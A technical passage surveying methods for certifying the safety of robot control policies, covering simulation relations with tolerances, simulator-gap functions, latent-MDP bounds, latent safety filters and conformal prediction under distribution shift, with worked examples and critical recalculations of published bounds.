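The interface is the rule that chooses the real system's action. It may use the model's action and the current states of both systems, so it can correct a difference between those states before it grows.

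The third condition also needs a coupling, which is a joint distribution for the two next states that leaves each system's own probabilities unchanged. The robot stops at mark A with probability 0.9 in the model and 0.8 in reality, and otherwise at mark B. If the two stops are independent, they agree with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so δ is 0.26. A better coupling has both stop at A with probability 0.8 and both at B with probability 0.1, which reduces δ to 0.1. When η = 0, the smallest possible δ is the total variation distance, which is 0.1 here. But if the marks are 2 cm apart and η is 2 cm, every combination counts as a pair and δ is 0.

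The certificate pays for both tolerances. Haesaert and Soudjani (2018), in *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems*, give the bound in this form:

real probability ≥ model probability for the tightened task − (1 − (1 − δ)^H)

The verifier tightens a reach-avoid task by shrinking the goal by η on every side and enlarging the unsafe set by η. Any real run within η of a successful model run then also succeeds. The last term is the uniform bound from the overlap argument, with δ in place of ε.

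### A worked example

A robot driving down a corridor must stay within 8 cm of the centre line for 49 steps and be within 6 cm of it at step 50, when it enters a charging dock. In the model, its sideways position changes from x̂ to x̂ + û + w at each step, where û is the steering action and w is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The policy steers straight back to the centre, so û = −x̂.

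The real floor is uneven and pushes the robot sideways by up to 1 cm per step, depending on its position. Once in 1,000 steps, a wheel slips and may throw the robot any distance. The interface sets the real steering action to u = û + (x̂ − x), where x is the real position and the term in brackets removes the current displacement. If both robots then receive the same noise, their next positions differ only by the newest push, so η is 1 cm. A wheel slip can make the difference larger, so δ is 0.001.

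| Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Original task in the model | 0.994 |
| Unsafe set enlarged by 1 cm | 0.975 |
| Goal also shrunk by 1 cm | 0.965 |
| Loss from δ over 50 steps subtracted | 0.917 |

A total variation bound would have guaranteed nothing here, because a 1 cm push against 2 cm noise already makes the one-step error about 0.2. Without the interface's correction, the pushes could add up to 50 cm, far more than the corridor allows.

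The worst real robot that fits this description is pushed steadily to one side, has fatal wheel slips, and succeeds with probability 0.934. Most of the difference from 0.917 arises because the tightened task guards against pushes to both the left and the right.

In this example x̂ cancels out, and the real robot steers by −x. In general, its controller must keep a copy of the model's state and update it using the same noise that affected the robot. To separate that noise from other influences, the controller needs to know the real dynamics. Haesaert and Soudjani therefore prove that a suitable controller exists for each real system within the tolerances, not that one controller works for all of them. This is a serious limitation when the real dynamics are unknown.

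### What the tolerances cost in practice

Subtracting the loss for all H steps makes the bound useless for tasks without a time limit. Haesaert and Soudjani therefore subtract δ inside the backward recursion:

V(k, s) = max(0, Σ P(s′ | s) · V(k − 1, s′) − δ)

If a displacement of η could change whether a state counts as safe or as the goal, the recursion uses the less favourable case. For η = 0, the total loss is provably at most δ times the expected number of steps until the run either reaches the goal or can no longer reach it. This bound has the same form as the occupancy bound, and it remains informative without a time limit as long as the expected number of steps is finite.

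In one of their examples, a model with one variable replaces a system with three. The task is to bring the output into the interval from −2 to 2 and keep it there for a few steps. The relation has η = 1.2266 and δ = 0.03, which shrinks the interval to about −0.77 to 0.77. Over 50 steps, the simple bound would also subtract 0.78 from the guaranteed probability. Leaving out two variables weakens the guarantee considerably here, even though both systems are known linear equations.

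The other example keeps both variables of a robot that has to collect a package and deliver it without hitting obstacles. The model divides a 20-by-20 area into cells, and η is 0.6, half the diagonal of a cell. The interface completely cancels the previous step's rounding error, so δ is 0. But the correction can use up to 0.6 of the control input, which is limited to 1 in each direction, so the model's own actions have to leave room for it. The certified probability was lower where the robot had to use a narrow passage, because widening the obstacles by η removes a larger share of a narrow passage than of a wide one. A simulation of the original equations stood in for the real robot.

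Larger systems require building the relation from parts. *Compositional Abstraction-Based Synthesis of General MDPs via Approximate Probabilistic Relations* (Lavaei, Soudjani and Zamani, 2019) relates each subsystem to its own simplified version and gives conditions under which the relations still hold when the subsystems influence each other. It reduces a network of four nonlinear subsystems from 12 variables to 4. The backward recursion can still be too large after such a reduction. For several agents with independent dynamics and a shared task, *Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) stores the reach-avoid probabilities as sums of products of functions that each involve only one agent.

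When the search for a controller fails, a simulation relation can't establish whether the real system is unable to do the task or the model is too crude. Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems*, address this with a relation that works in both directions. They compare a noisy system with its noise-free version and, as in the contracting case above, assume that runs from different starting points approach each other, up to a constant that depends on the noise (incremental stability). They tested the method on heating controls for buildings with 6 to 14 rooms, where the original system was again a set of equations. Building a single model of all the rooms at once failed beyond ten rooms. The bound is on the average displacement, or the average of a power of it, so converting it into a probability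 of staying safe runs into the difficulty described above.

### Measuring the discrepancy in a simulator

An engineer may have no usable equations for a physics simulator but can start it in any state and observe the result. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) uses such runs to bound the difference between a simple set of equations f and a simulator f̂. Its simulation-gap function γ(x, u) bounds the difference in each state variable after one step, for every state x and control input u.

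The method first chooses a grid of states and inputs fine enough that every possible state and input is close to a grid point. It runs the equations and the simulator for one step from each point and records the discrepancy. A neural network then learns a function that is at least as large as every recorded discrepancy, but otherwise as small as possible.

The discrepancy could be larger between grid points. If it changes by at most L₂ per unit of distance, the network's output changes by at most L₁, and no point is further than r from the grid, then adding (L₁ + L₂) · r to the output gives a bound that holds over the whole space. Sangeerth and Jagtap apply the same principle with separate constants for states and inputs. They estimate the constants for the discrepancy from data, so the guarantee for unseen states depends on the accuracy of those estimates. As with the wall on the cart's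 track, no finite constant bounds the change at a collision.

Finally, the engineer designs a single controller that must work for the equations plus any disturbance up to γ(x, u). Unlike the simulation relation, this does not require a controller that uses the simulator's dynamics.

Sangeerth and Jagtap applied the method to a small robot that can drive in any direction, with the simulator Gazebo as the "real" system. The network's largest output was 0.11 m for one coordinate. With their constants, extending the bound to the points between grid points adds about 0.20 m, mostly because of the network's Lipschitz constant of 10. The total is about 0.31 m. At its top speed of 1 m/s, the robot moves 0.3 m along each axis in one time step, so the bound allows an error as large as the movement being predicted. Collecting the data and training took about a day and a half.

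### When the simulator is noisy

The method above assumes that the simulator always produces the same next state from the same state and input. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* tests what happens when this is false, using a noisy Gazebo simulation of a TurtleBot, a small two-wheeled robot. With a controller designed using a noise-free gap function, the robot hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting position.

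The new method runs each one-step simulation 1,000 times and compares the average next state with the one the equations predict. It adds a margin for sampling error using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average can be far from its expected value if the variance has a known bound. A controller designed with the new gap function had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting position.

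In the second case study, a pendulum simulated in PyBullet had to stay within a range of angles and speeds. The pendulum left this range with a controller based on the noise-free gap function. With the new controller, the average of 1,000 runs stayed within it.

| System | "Real" system | Reported confidence | Data collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot | Gazebo | 95.95% | 8.7 hours |
| Pendulum | PyBullet | 93.8% | 0.4 hours |

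The confidence levels apply to the average next state, from which the paper derives a claim about the average trajectory. The average trajectory can be safe even when individual runs are not. For example, if half the robots hit an obstacle on the left and half hit one on the right, their average path runs safely between the two. The 1,000 collision-free runs are better evidence of safety because they show, at 95% confidence, that the collision probability is below about 0.3%, though only from that starting position in Gazebo.

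The reported confidence is also doubtful. For the TurtleBot's first coordinate, Chebyshev's inequality gives a failure probability of 0.07 with the paper's own variance bound, tolerance and sample size, but the paper reports 0.0028. Recalculating all the terms lowers the overall confidence from 95.95% to about 57%. The proof also applies the inequality to each combination of state and input separately. A bound that holds at all grid points at once would require adding up their failure probabilities, as with the intervals in an interval MDP.

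The gap is about 11 cm per step in each position coordinate, but the robot can drive at most 1 cm in a 0.01-second step. No controller could guarantee progress against a disturbance about eleven times as large as the robot's maximum movement, so the successful runs cannot follow from the printed bound alone.

Both papers bound the gap between a set of equations and a simulator, and assume that the simulator is close to reality. Neither includes measurements from a physical robot. If the real next state can differ from the simulator's by up to γ′, the equations can be wrong by up to γ + γ′, and these experiments don't bound γ′. Repeating the procedure on hardware would require placing the robot in every state on the grid, at the right speed, and in the noisy case doing so 1,000 times for each control input. The paper on noisy simulators leaves measurements with real data to future work.

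## Guarantees proven in a learned latent space

An engineer can divide the values of a few variables into cells by hand, but not the pixels of a camera image. A neural network can choose the cells instead. This network, an encoder φ, maps each real state to one of finitely many codes, called latent states. A second network predicts the probability of each next latent state from the current one and an action. Together they define a latent MDP small enough for a model checker to analyze, even if nobody has written equations for the real system.

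The model checker returns a probability for the latent MDP. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) derived a bound on how far this probability can be from the real system's. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023), by the same authors, made this bound part of the training objective. Both papers used five standard simulated control tasks as the real system.

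### A distance between behaviors

Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels (such as "unsafe" or "goal") and the same rewards, and if every action gives them the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. The bisimulation distance turns this yes-or-no test into a number. For a fixed policy and a safety requirement, rewards don't matter. The distance is then 1 if the labels differ, and otherwise

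d(s₁, s₂) = γ · W_d(next states of s₁, next states of s₂)

Here γ is the discount factor, and W_d is the Wasserstein distance, with d measuring how far probability moves from one state to another. The definition of d therefore refers to d itself, but it has exactly one solution if γ is below 1.

Take the safe state with a leak from the simulation lemma, which moves to an unsafe state with probability ε per step, and compare it with a safe state that has no leak. With probability ε the next states have different labels and are at distance 1, and otherwise they are at the same distance as before:

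d = γ · (ε · 1 + (1 − ε) · d), so d = γε / (1 − γ(1 − ε))

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the distance d between the two states is 0.09. Their discounted probabilities of ever becoming unsafe, which weight a failure at step t by γ^t, also differ by 0.09. In general, any discounted reach-avoid probability differs between two states by at most their distance.

### Two losses that an engineer can estimate

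Nobody can compute this distance for a system with unknown dynamics, so Delgrange and colleagues bound it using two averages called local losses. The reward loss L_R is the average difference between the real reward and the latent MDP's reward. The transition loss L_P is the average distance between the distribution over latent states obtained by taking a real step and encoding the result, and the distribution the latent MDP predicts.

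Both averages are over the states that the policy visits in the real system in the long run. The bound is

average distance between a real state and its code ≤ (L_R + γ · L_P) / (1 − γ)

This bound has the same form as the discounted simulation lemma, but uses an average error instead of the worst-case error. It requires bounded rewards, a system that keeps returning to its starting conditions (as a task divided into episodes does), and an encoder that preserves labels. For reach-avoid probabilities, the reward loss drops out and the bound becomes γ · L_P / (1 − γ).

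The transition loss L_P is easy to estimate. After each real step, the engineer looks up the probability that the latent MDP gave to the code that came next, and subtracts it from 1. The average of these numbers is an upper bound on L_P, apart from sampling error. By the usual form of Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 steps are enough for a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, assuming independent samples. Successive steps of one run are not independent, so a careful estimate needs more steps.

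The estimate can be much too high if the real system is random. Suppose a robot goes left or right with probability 0.5 each, and the latent MDP predicts exactly that. The true loss is 0, but the estimate is 0.5, because the model assigns probability 0.5 to whichever move the robot makes.

### Training a model and a policy together

The 2023 method starts with a policy that has already learned its task, and trains the latent MDP on that policy's runs:

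1. The encoder turns each recorded state into a string of bits. For CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, there are nine bits. A known rule fills in three of them with labels, and the network learns the other six.
2. The latent MDP predicts the reward and the next code, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the original state from its code.
3. Training reduces the reconstruction error, the reward loss, the transition loss and a fourth term. This last term measures how far the encoded runs of the original policy differ from the runs that a new, simpler policy produces in the latent MDP.
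4. Two further networks, trained alongside the others, estimate the Wasserstein distances in these terms.

The new policy in the third step is called the distilled policy. It is needed because the original policy chooses actions from the full real state and may act differently in two states with the same code. Only the code is available in the latent MDP, so the model checker cannot run the original policy there. The distilled policy uses only the code, and it can also control the real system through the encoder. The guarantee covers the distilled policy, which the engineer therefore has to deploy.

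On the five tasks, the distilled policies matched the original ones in the simulator, and training was up to ten times faster than with the 2021 method. Delgrange and colleagues found that distilling policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots, took a lot of work.

The 2021 method also tended to give every state the same code unless training included countermeasures. With only one code, the next code is always known, so the transition loss is 0 even though the model contains no information. The label bits keep such a model from being mistaken for a good one, because the latent MDP still has to predict when a label will change.

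### The bounds in the published results

Putting numbers into the bound requires knowing the scale of the transition loss. Training uses Euclidean distances between codes, but the appendix of the 2023 paper shows that the final, discrete codes use a simpler metric, in which the distance is 0 if two codes are identical and 1 otherwise. The Wasserstein distance then equals the total variation distance, so the transition loss already lies between 0 and 1, and rescaling cannot make it smaller.

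At γ = 0.99, the bound for reach-avoid probabilities is 99 times the transition loss.

| Task | Latent states | Transition loss, at most | Bound on the average gap | Verified failure value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.400 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.382 | 37.8 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 64.3 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 53.4 | 0.035 |

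All five bounds exceed 1, so they are vacuous. The transition loss would have to be below 0.0101 for a bound to fall below 1. Limiting the average gap to 0.01 would require a loss of about 0.0001, which is roughly 1,300 times smaller than LunarLander's and 4,000 times smaller than CartPole's. Estimating the loss to within 0.0001 would require about 150 million steps.

Even a sharper formula leaves the certificates too loose to be useful. If the loss were the same in every state, the formula for the leaking state would apply, with the loss in place of ε. It gives a gap between the verified and real failure values of 0.975 for CartPole and 0.929 for LunarLander, so a verified value of 0.07 for LunarLander would be compatible with a real value of 0.999.

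These bounds also concern an average over visited states, whereas a certificate usually concerns the start of a run. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, prove a version for the start of an episode:

gap at the start ≤ L_P · (average episode length) / (1 − γ)

The extra factor appears because the average covers many states, and the whole gap could be at the start state. For 200-step episodes, CartPole's bound rises to about 8,000, and a gap of 0.01 would need a transition loss of 0.0000005.

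The failure values are also discounted, so they are lower than the failure probabilities. If all CartPole failures happened at step 100, a value of 0.032 would mean that 8.7% of runs fail. In Acrobot, a jointed arm has to swing up to a target height, and a run fails if the episode ends before it does. If episodes end after 500 steps, the usual limit for this task, each failure counts as only 0.0066. A value of 0.002 would then mean that roughly one run in three fails.

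### Why the loss is so high

A high estimated transition loss does not necessarily mean that the latent MDP is a poor model. Delgrange and colleagues point out that the estimate includes the latent MDP's own randomness, so the true loss is often lower. But this explains little of the loss in the four tasks other than LunarLander, because the current state and action fully determine the simulator's next state in those tasks. Except at resets between episodes, only one code can come next, which makes the estimated loss equal to the true loss.

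Dividing a continuous space into cells can by itself produce a high transition loss. Suppose a robot moves along a line by 0.3 cell widths per step. From 70% of the positions in a cell it stays in the same cell, and from the other 30% it enters the next one. The latent code doesn't record the position within the cell, so the best latent MDP predicts a 0.7 probability of staying and a 0.3 probability of moving on. This prediction is off by 0.3 in 70% of cases and by 0.7 in the rest, so the transition loss is 0.42, about the same as CartPole's.

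This latent MDP is nevertheless accurate. From a random point in one cell, the discounted probability of reaching a goal ten cells ahead is 0.724 for the real robot and 0.718 in the latent MDP. The bound only guarantees that the two differ by at most 42. Smaller cells wouldn't help either. If they were eleven times narrower, the robot would move 3.3 cells per step, and the loss would again be 0.42. The total variation distance causes this problem, as it did for the two robots that stopped 1 cm apart.

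The published results give some evidence that the latent MDPs are useful. Their predictions are far better than chance. In CartPole, the latent MDP assigned an average probability of about 0.6 to the code that came next, out of 512 possible codes. Some of this accuracy may be easy to achieve, since a slow-moving system often keeps the same code for several steps. Delgrange and colleagues also compared the distilled policy's discounted return in the latent MDP with its measured return in the simulator. They differed by 0.04 for LunarLander and by between 2.2 and 4.3 for the other tasks. Under the paper's assumption that rewards lie between −0.5 and 0.5, returns can range from −50 to 50. The results table does not include measured failure rates, which would be the most direct check on the verified failure values.

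Testing the policy directly would also give a better bound from the same amount of data. The 15,000 steps needed to estimate the transition loss amount to 75 CartPole episodes of 200 steps, which by Hoeffding's inequality are enough to estimate the failure probability to within 0.16 at 95% confidence. A latent MDP does let an engineer check many requirements without collecting new runs, but each answer is only as reliable as the bound that connects it to the real system.

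### Combining policies for a larger task

The 2024 work applies latent models to a task that is too long for ordinary deep reinforcement learning. An agent must cross a simulated grid world of 20 × 20-cell rooms while avoiding moving adversaries. Delgrange and colleagues train four policies, one for exiting a room on each side. The policies learn directly from latent codes, so they don't need to be distilled. A planner then uses the latent models to choose which policy to run in each room.

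The agent reached its goal in 55% to 70% of runs through nine rooms, while a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm failed to learn the task. The bounds did not improve. The transition losses were between 0.48 and 0.78, so at γ = 0.99 the upper bound on the average gap in a single room ranged from 48 to 77, depending on the policy.

The paper also compares the latent models' predictions with measurements in the grid world, which again served as the real system.

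| Rooms | Life points | Success rate | Discounted value, measured | Discounted value, latent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.075 | 0.138 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.010 | 0.434 |
| 25 | 3 | 0.49 | 0.0078 | 0.176 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.0083 | 0.346 |
| 49 | 7 | 0.027 | 0.0000056 | 0.0042 |

In the table, the latent model's discounted value is too high in all five settings, by factors from 1.8 to about 760, although Delgrange and colleagues describe the observed values as close to the predicted ones. Overestimates are the dangerous kind of error for a safety certificate. Timing may explain part of the error. In the second row, a success rate of 0.70 and a discounted value of 0.010 imply that successful runs took roughly 420 steps, whereas the predicted value of 0.434 is possible only if some runs arrive within 83 steps.

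Combining policies also changes how often the agent enters a room at each position, and therefore which states it visits. The theory accounts for this by multiplying the transition losses by a factor κ. When training covers the same entry positions as the finished system, κ can be the largest ratio between an entry position's probabilities in training and in use, raised to the power of the number of states. If that ratio is 1.01 and there are 1,000 states, κ is about 21,000.

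### Safety filters inside a world model

A safety filter lets another policy or a human operator control a robot until the next action would make a failure unavoidable, then substitutes a safer action. In 2025, Kensuke Nakamura, Lasse Peters and Andrea Bajcsy introduced latent safety filters, which use a world model trained on camera images to calculate when to intervene and which action to substitute. These filters are designed for failures that are easy to recognise in an image but hard to define with equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag.

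A classifier trained on labelled examples gives each latent state z a safety margin m(z), which is negative if the state is a failure. The filter then needs a function V that satisfies

V(z) = min( m(z), max over actions of V(next latent state) )

V(z) is the lowest margin on the best run from latent state z. If V(z) is positive, some sequence of actions avoids failure in the world model's predictions. The latent space is too large to compute V exactly, so a reinforcement learning algorithm approximates it from predicted runs.

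The experiments included simulated tasks and a physical robot arm. On the arm, the filter overrode learned policies and human operators to keep them from spilling a bag's contents or toppling nearby objects. This is evidence from real hardware, which the work on latent MDPs lacks, but it is not a proof. The world model, the classifier and V are all learned approximations, and no theorem bounds their combined error, so the evidence for safety is the number of successful trials.

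A later version, from 2025, also treats a latent state as unsafe if the world model's predictions there are too uncertain. This helps in unfamiliar situations, provided the uncertainty measure is high where the model is wrong.

### Safe and unsafe states with the same code

A proof about latent states gives the same guarantee to all real states that share a code. Suppose a robot approaches a wall and the encoder records its position but not its speed. In 999 of 1,000 visits to this code, the robot is slow enough to stop, and in the other it is too fast and certain to crash. The latent MDP correctly assigns the code a crash probability of 0.001, so the model checker certifies a 0.999 probability of staying safe, even though the real probability is 0 when the robot is too fast.

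The transition loss barely reflects the problem. The prediction is off by 0.001 for the slow robot and by 0.999 for the fast one, but the average is about 0.002, far below every loss in the published results. The theorem still holds because it bounds only the average gap.

Delgrange and colleagues also prove a bound for two particular states s₁ and s₂ with the same code. It multiplies the average bound by

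1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂)

where ξ(s) is the long-run fraction of time that the policy spends in state s. If one state takes up a tenth of the time and the other a thousandth, the multiplier is 1,010. To guarantee that their discounted failure probabilities differ by at most 0.1, the transition loss would have to be about 0.000001. The bound is therefore weakest for rarely visited states, which are often the dangerous ones. When positions and speeds are real numbers, the policy usually spends a zero fraction of its time in any exact state, and the bound is infinite.

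The label bits ensure that a state that is already unsafe never shares a code with a safe one, as long as the labelling rule can recognise the unsafe state. They don't separate two states that are both safe now if one of them is about to fail. In CartPole, the six learned bits provide only 64 codes for each combination of labels, and these have to cover every combination of cart position, cart velocity, pole angle and pole angular velocity.

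Merging states also limits what the policy can do. If the slow robot should brake and the fast one should swerve, a policy that receives only their shared code cannot do both. A finer code can fix this if the sensors measure speed. A memory of earlier observations can also fix it.

Neither helps if the sensors never pick up the relevant difference. A 2025 paper from the group that developed latent safety filters examined failures caused by overheating, which an ordinary camera may not show. Filters trained only on camera images could learn to avoid seeing a failure instead of preventing it. Adding other sensor data during training improved the latent states, and the robot then needed only its camera during operation. But the engineers had to know beforehand that temperature mattered.

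## Correcting the guarantee with trajectories from the real system

An engineer who can run the policy on the real system can measure the gap more directly than by adding up one-step errors. The engineer starts the model and the real system in the same state, runs both to the end, and records how far apart they get.

### The largest deviation in each pair

Conformal prediction turns these measurements into a bound for a future run. The engineer draws k starting states at random from the distribution the robot will face, runs the policy from each state once in the model and once in reality, and scores each pair by the largest distance between the two trajectories at any step.

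The next pair will have a score too. If all k + 1 scores come independently from the same distribution, the new one is equally likely to take any rank among them. It therefore exceeds the r-th smallest old score with probability at most (k + 1 − r) / (k + 1). To keep this at or below a chosen failure level α, the engineer rounds up

r = (k + 1) · (1 − α)

to a whole number and takes the r-th smallest score as the bound Δ. With 199 pairs and α = 0.05, r is 190, so Δ is the tenth-largest deviation.

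The verifier then widens every set of states that the model can reach by Δ. If the widened sets avoid the unsafe states and end in the goal, the real run succeeds with probability at least 1 − α. If the model is itself random and completes the task with a margin of Δ with probability p, then

real probability ≥ p − α

because the real run can fail only if the model's run misses the margin or the two runs drift apart by more than Δ. With p = 0.985 and α = 0.01, the guarantee is 0.975. The horizon H does not appear in this formula, whereas a one-step error of 0.001 over 1,000 steps reduced the same certificate to about 0.35. But H still matters through Δ. If small errors grow quickly, as with the tilting pole, Δ may be so large that no run of the model has enough margin.

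The rank r cannot be larger than k, since no score lies beyond the largest one. This requires (k + 1)(1 − α) ≤ k, or

k ≥ 1/α − 1

| Failure level α | Fewest paired runs | Robot time at 100 seconds per run | Runs for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 32 minutes | 59 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 2.8 hours | 299 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 28 hours | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 9,999 | 12 days | 29,956 |

The last column is included because the conformal guarantee combines two probabilities that a certificate usually gives separately. The failure level α is an average over both the next run and the data sets the engineer might have collected. With 99 pairs and α = 0.01, Δ is the largest deviation observed, and in 37% of data sets more than 1% of future runs will exceed it. An engineer who wants to be 95% confident that at most 1% of future runs will exceed the Δ from a particular data set needs about three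 times as many pairs.

### Replacing a camera with a network

In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) apply this method to controllers that receive only camera images. They know the equations of motion but have no equations for the camera, so their world model uses a neural network to turn a state, such as the position and angle of a pole, into a 96 × 96 pixel greyscale image.

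Earlier work used image generators that take random inputs as well as the state, to vary the images. The random inputs have no physical meaning, so nobody knows which values a verifier should allow, and allowing a wide range makes the set of possible images very large. Geng and colleagues remove the random inputs, so each state gives exactly one image. They train the generator on 10,000 pairs of states and images, and penalise it both for wrong pixels and for images that make the controller choose a different action.

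The verifier represents a set of states as a star set, which contains all points

c + V · a, for every a with C · a ≤ d

Here c is a centre, the columns of V are directions, and the inequalities limit how far the set extends in each direction. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix A and adds b maps this set exactly to another star set, with centre A · c + b and directions A · V. For the nonlinear layers, the verifier encloses the true output between straight lines, which makes the set somewhat too large. At every time step, the verifier passes the star set through the image network and the controller to compute the range of possible actions, then uses the equations of motion to compute a box containing all possible next states.

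The tests used three standard control tasks and treated the simulator and its rendered images as the real system. The goal was to be in a target region at step 20, which is 0.4 seconds into the usual version of CartPole. Geng and colleagues divided the starting states into 3,600 to 6,400 small cells per task and verified each cell separately, which took 1.5 to 3.5 hours on 64 processor cores. To find out which cells really succeed, they ran 100 simulations from each.

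| Task | Δ at 95%, older image generator | Δ at 95%, new network | Successful cells certified without widening | Successful cells certified with widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1.472 | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |
| MountainCar | 0.054 | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 0.358 | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |

The paper's text is inconsistent about whether its recall figures count successful or unsuccessful cells. Only counting successful cells makes sense for the new network, because widening can never make more cells pass.

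The CartPole result drops because the pole has to end within 12 degrees (0.209 radians) of vertical. Widening by 0.093 radians takes away almost half of that on each side, and some of the starting angles were already close to 7 degrees. With the older generator, Δ exceeds the whole permitted angle for both CartPole and Pendulum, so no cell could pass. The penalty for changing the controller's action reduced Δ by 9% to 24% compared with training on pixels alone.

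Some of the loss is avoidable. The score adds up the deviations in all state variables, even when they have different units, and the verifier widens each variable by the full total. Measuring each deviation relative to the margin available for that variable would reduce the loss.

These results cover only errors in the images, because the model and the "real" system have the same equations of motion. On a physical cart, the paired runs would also include errors in friction or motor strength, and Δ would be larger.

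### An average over starting states

Conformal prediction guarantees that 95% of runs from randomly drawn starting states will stay within Δ, but it does not guarantee this for each starting state. In CartPole, the 5% of runs that may exceed Δ could all start in the same 180 of the 3,600 cells, and every run from those cells could fail.

Geng and colleagues compute one Δ per task but report a verdict for each cell. For runs from certified cells, the theorem guarantees a success rate much lower than 95%. Up to 5% of all runs may exceed Δ, and at most 13% of CartPole's cells were certified. If starting states are spread evenly over the grid and all the runs that exceed Δ start in certified cells, 0.05 / 0.13, or 38%, of the runs from those cells could fail without contradicting the theorem. None of them failed in the simulations, which is good evidence about this example, but that evidence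 comes from the 100 test runs per cell and not from the conformal bound.

A separate bound for every cell would need at least 19 paired runs per cell, or 68,400 in total for CartPole. Even then, each guarantee would hold only on average over the starting states within a cell.

The bound also applies only to the policy used in the paired runs. A faster policy may reach speeds at which the model is less accurate, and scores from the original policy don't measure the error at those speeds. An engineer who uses the paired runs to retrain or select a policy also needs new pairs to compute the bound.

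A change in the environment has the same effect. If all the paired runs took place on dry days, the next run on a damp day comes from a different distribution, so its score is no longer equally likely to take any rank.

### Allowing for a bounded shift

An engineer who expects the environment to change a little can pay for some tolerance in advance. Suppose the distribution of scores may move by a total variation distance of at most r. The probability that a new score is below Δ then falls by at most r. So the engineer chooses Δ for the stricter failure level α − r, and the original promise of 1 − α still holds after the shift. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which uses such bounds to plan in changing environments, gives the correction in the form

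g(β) = max(0, β − r)

where β is the coverage before the shift and g(β) is the coverage that remains in the worst case.

Tolerating a shift of up to r requires more data and a larger Δ. The minimum number of paired runs is now 1/(α − r) − 1. For α = 0.05, a tolerance of r = 0.04 raises the minimum from 19 to 99. For α = 0.01, a tolerance of r = 0.009 raises it from 99 to 999. If r is at least α, no finite Δ works, because the shift alone could account for the entire failure level.

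Total variation and Kullback–Leibler divergence are both f-divergences, which compare two distributions by averaging a convex function f of the ratio of their probabilities. *Robust Validation* (2020) proves that for a broad class of f-divergences, the worst-case quantile is an ordinary quantile at a stricter level. That level depends on f, the size of the shift and α, but not on the distribution of the scores, so the engineer can calculate it before collecting any data.

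The choice of divergence matters most for rare failures. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new scores from the old ones is at most ρ, a failure level of α′ can rise to at most the value a > α′ that solves

a · ln(a / α′) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a) / (1 − α′)) = ρ

For α′ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.01, this gives a = 0.027. The same divergence only limits the total variation distance to 0.07, which would allow a failure level of 0.08.

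Neither distance works well for a small change that affects every run. If new tyres add exactly 1 mm to every deviation score, and the old scores were all multiples of 2 mm, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) allows for two changes at once: every score may move by up to η, and a fraction r of the probability may move anywhere. The engineer then takes the quantile for failure level α − r and adds η to it. For the tyres, η is 1 mm and r is 0. Here η and r play the same roles as η and δ in a simulation relation.

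A single limit on the overall shift can also make the guarantee more conservative than necessary. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) points out that the f-divergence method does not distinguish a change in the inputs, such as a new mix of starting positions for a robot, from a change in how outcomes depend on the inputs, such as a new floor. An engineer who knows the old and new mixes of starting positions can correct for that change by giving more weight to calibration runs whose starting positions have become more common, so only the new floor needs a worst-case allowance.

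None of this establishes a value for r. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), which predicts during a run whether a system will meet its requirements, assumes a limit on the f-divergence between the old and new distributions of whole trajectories. The same limit applies to the scores, because calculating a score from each trajectory cannot increase the divergence. But a limit on whole trajectories is a strong assumption. Deriving r = 0.04 over 1,000 steps from the uniform one-step bound requires the dynamics to change by at most about 0.00004 per step. A classifier that distinguishes old runs from new ones can't supply r either, because it gives only a lower bound on the shift, and r must be an upper bound.

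### Lowering the confidence when the assumptions look doubtful

An engineer can collect data in the new environment and calculate how far to trust the old certificate there, instead of fixing a tolerance beforehand. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems that estimate their own state from sensor data such as camera images. The controller and the equations of motion are known, and the uncertainty is in how often the estimate is wrong and by how much.

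Their method has three steps:

1. In the original environment, they divide the state space into tiles and record the estimates made in each. From the counts they compute an interval for the probability of each possible estimate, which gives an interval MDP.
2. A model checker computes the lowest success probability that these intervals allow.
3. In the new environment, they collect more estimates. For every tile, they use Bayes' rule to turn the new counts into a probability distribution over the true error rates, and calculate how much of it lies inside the old intervals.

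Suppose that the old interval for the probability of misjudging the position in one tile runs from 0.02 to 0.10, and that every error rate was equally plausible before the new data arrived. The probability that the true rate is inside the interval is 0.88 if 6 of 100 new images lead to a misjudgement, and 0.04 if 15 do. The certified success probability is the same in both cases, but the confidence that it applies is lower in the second.

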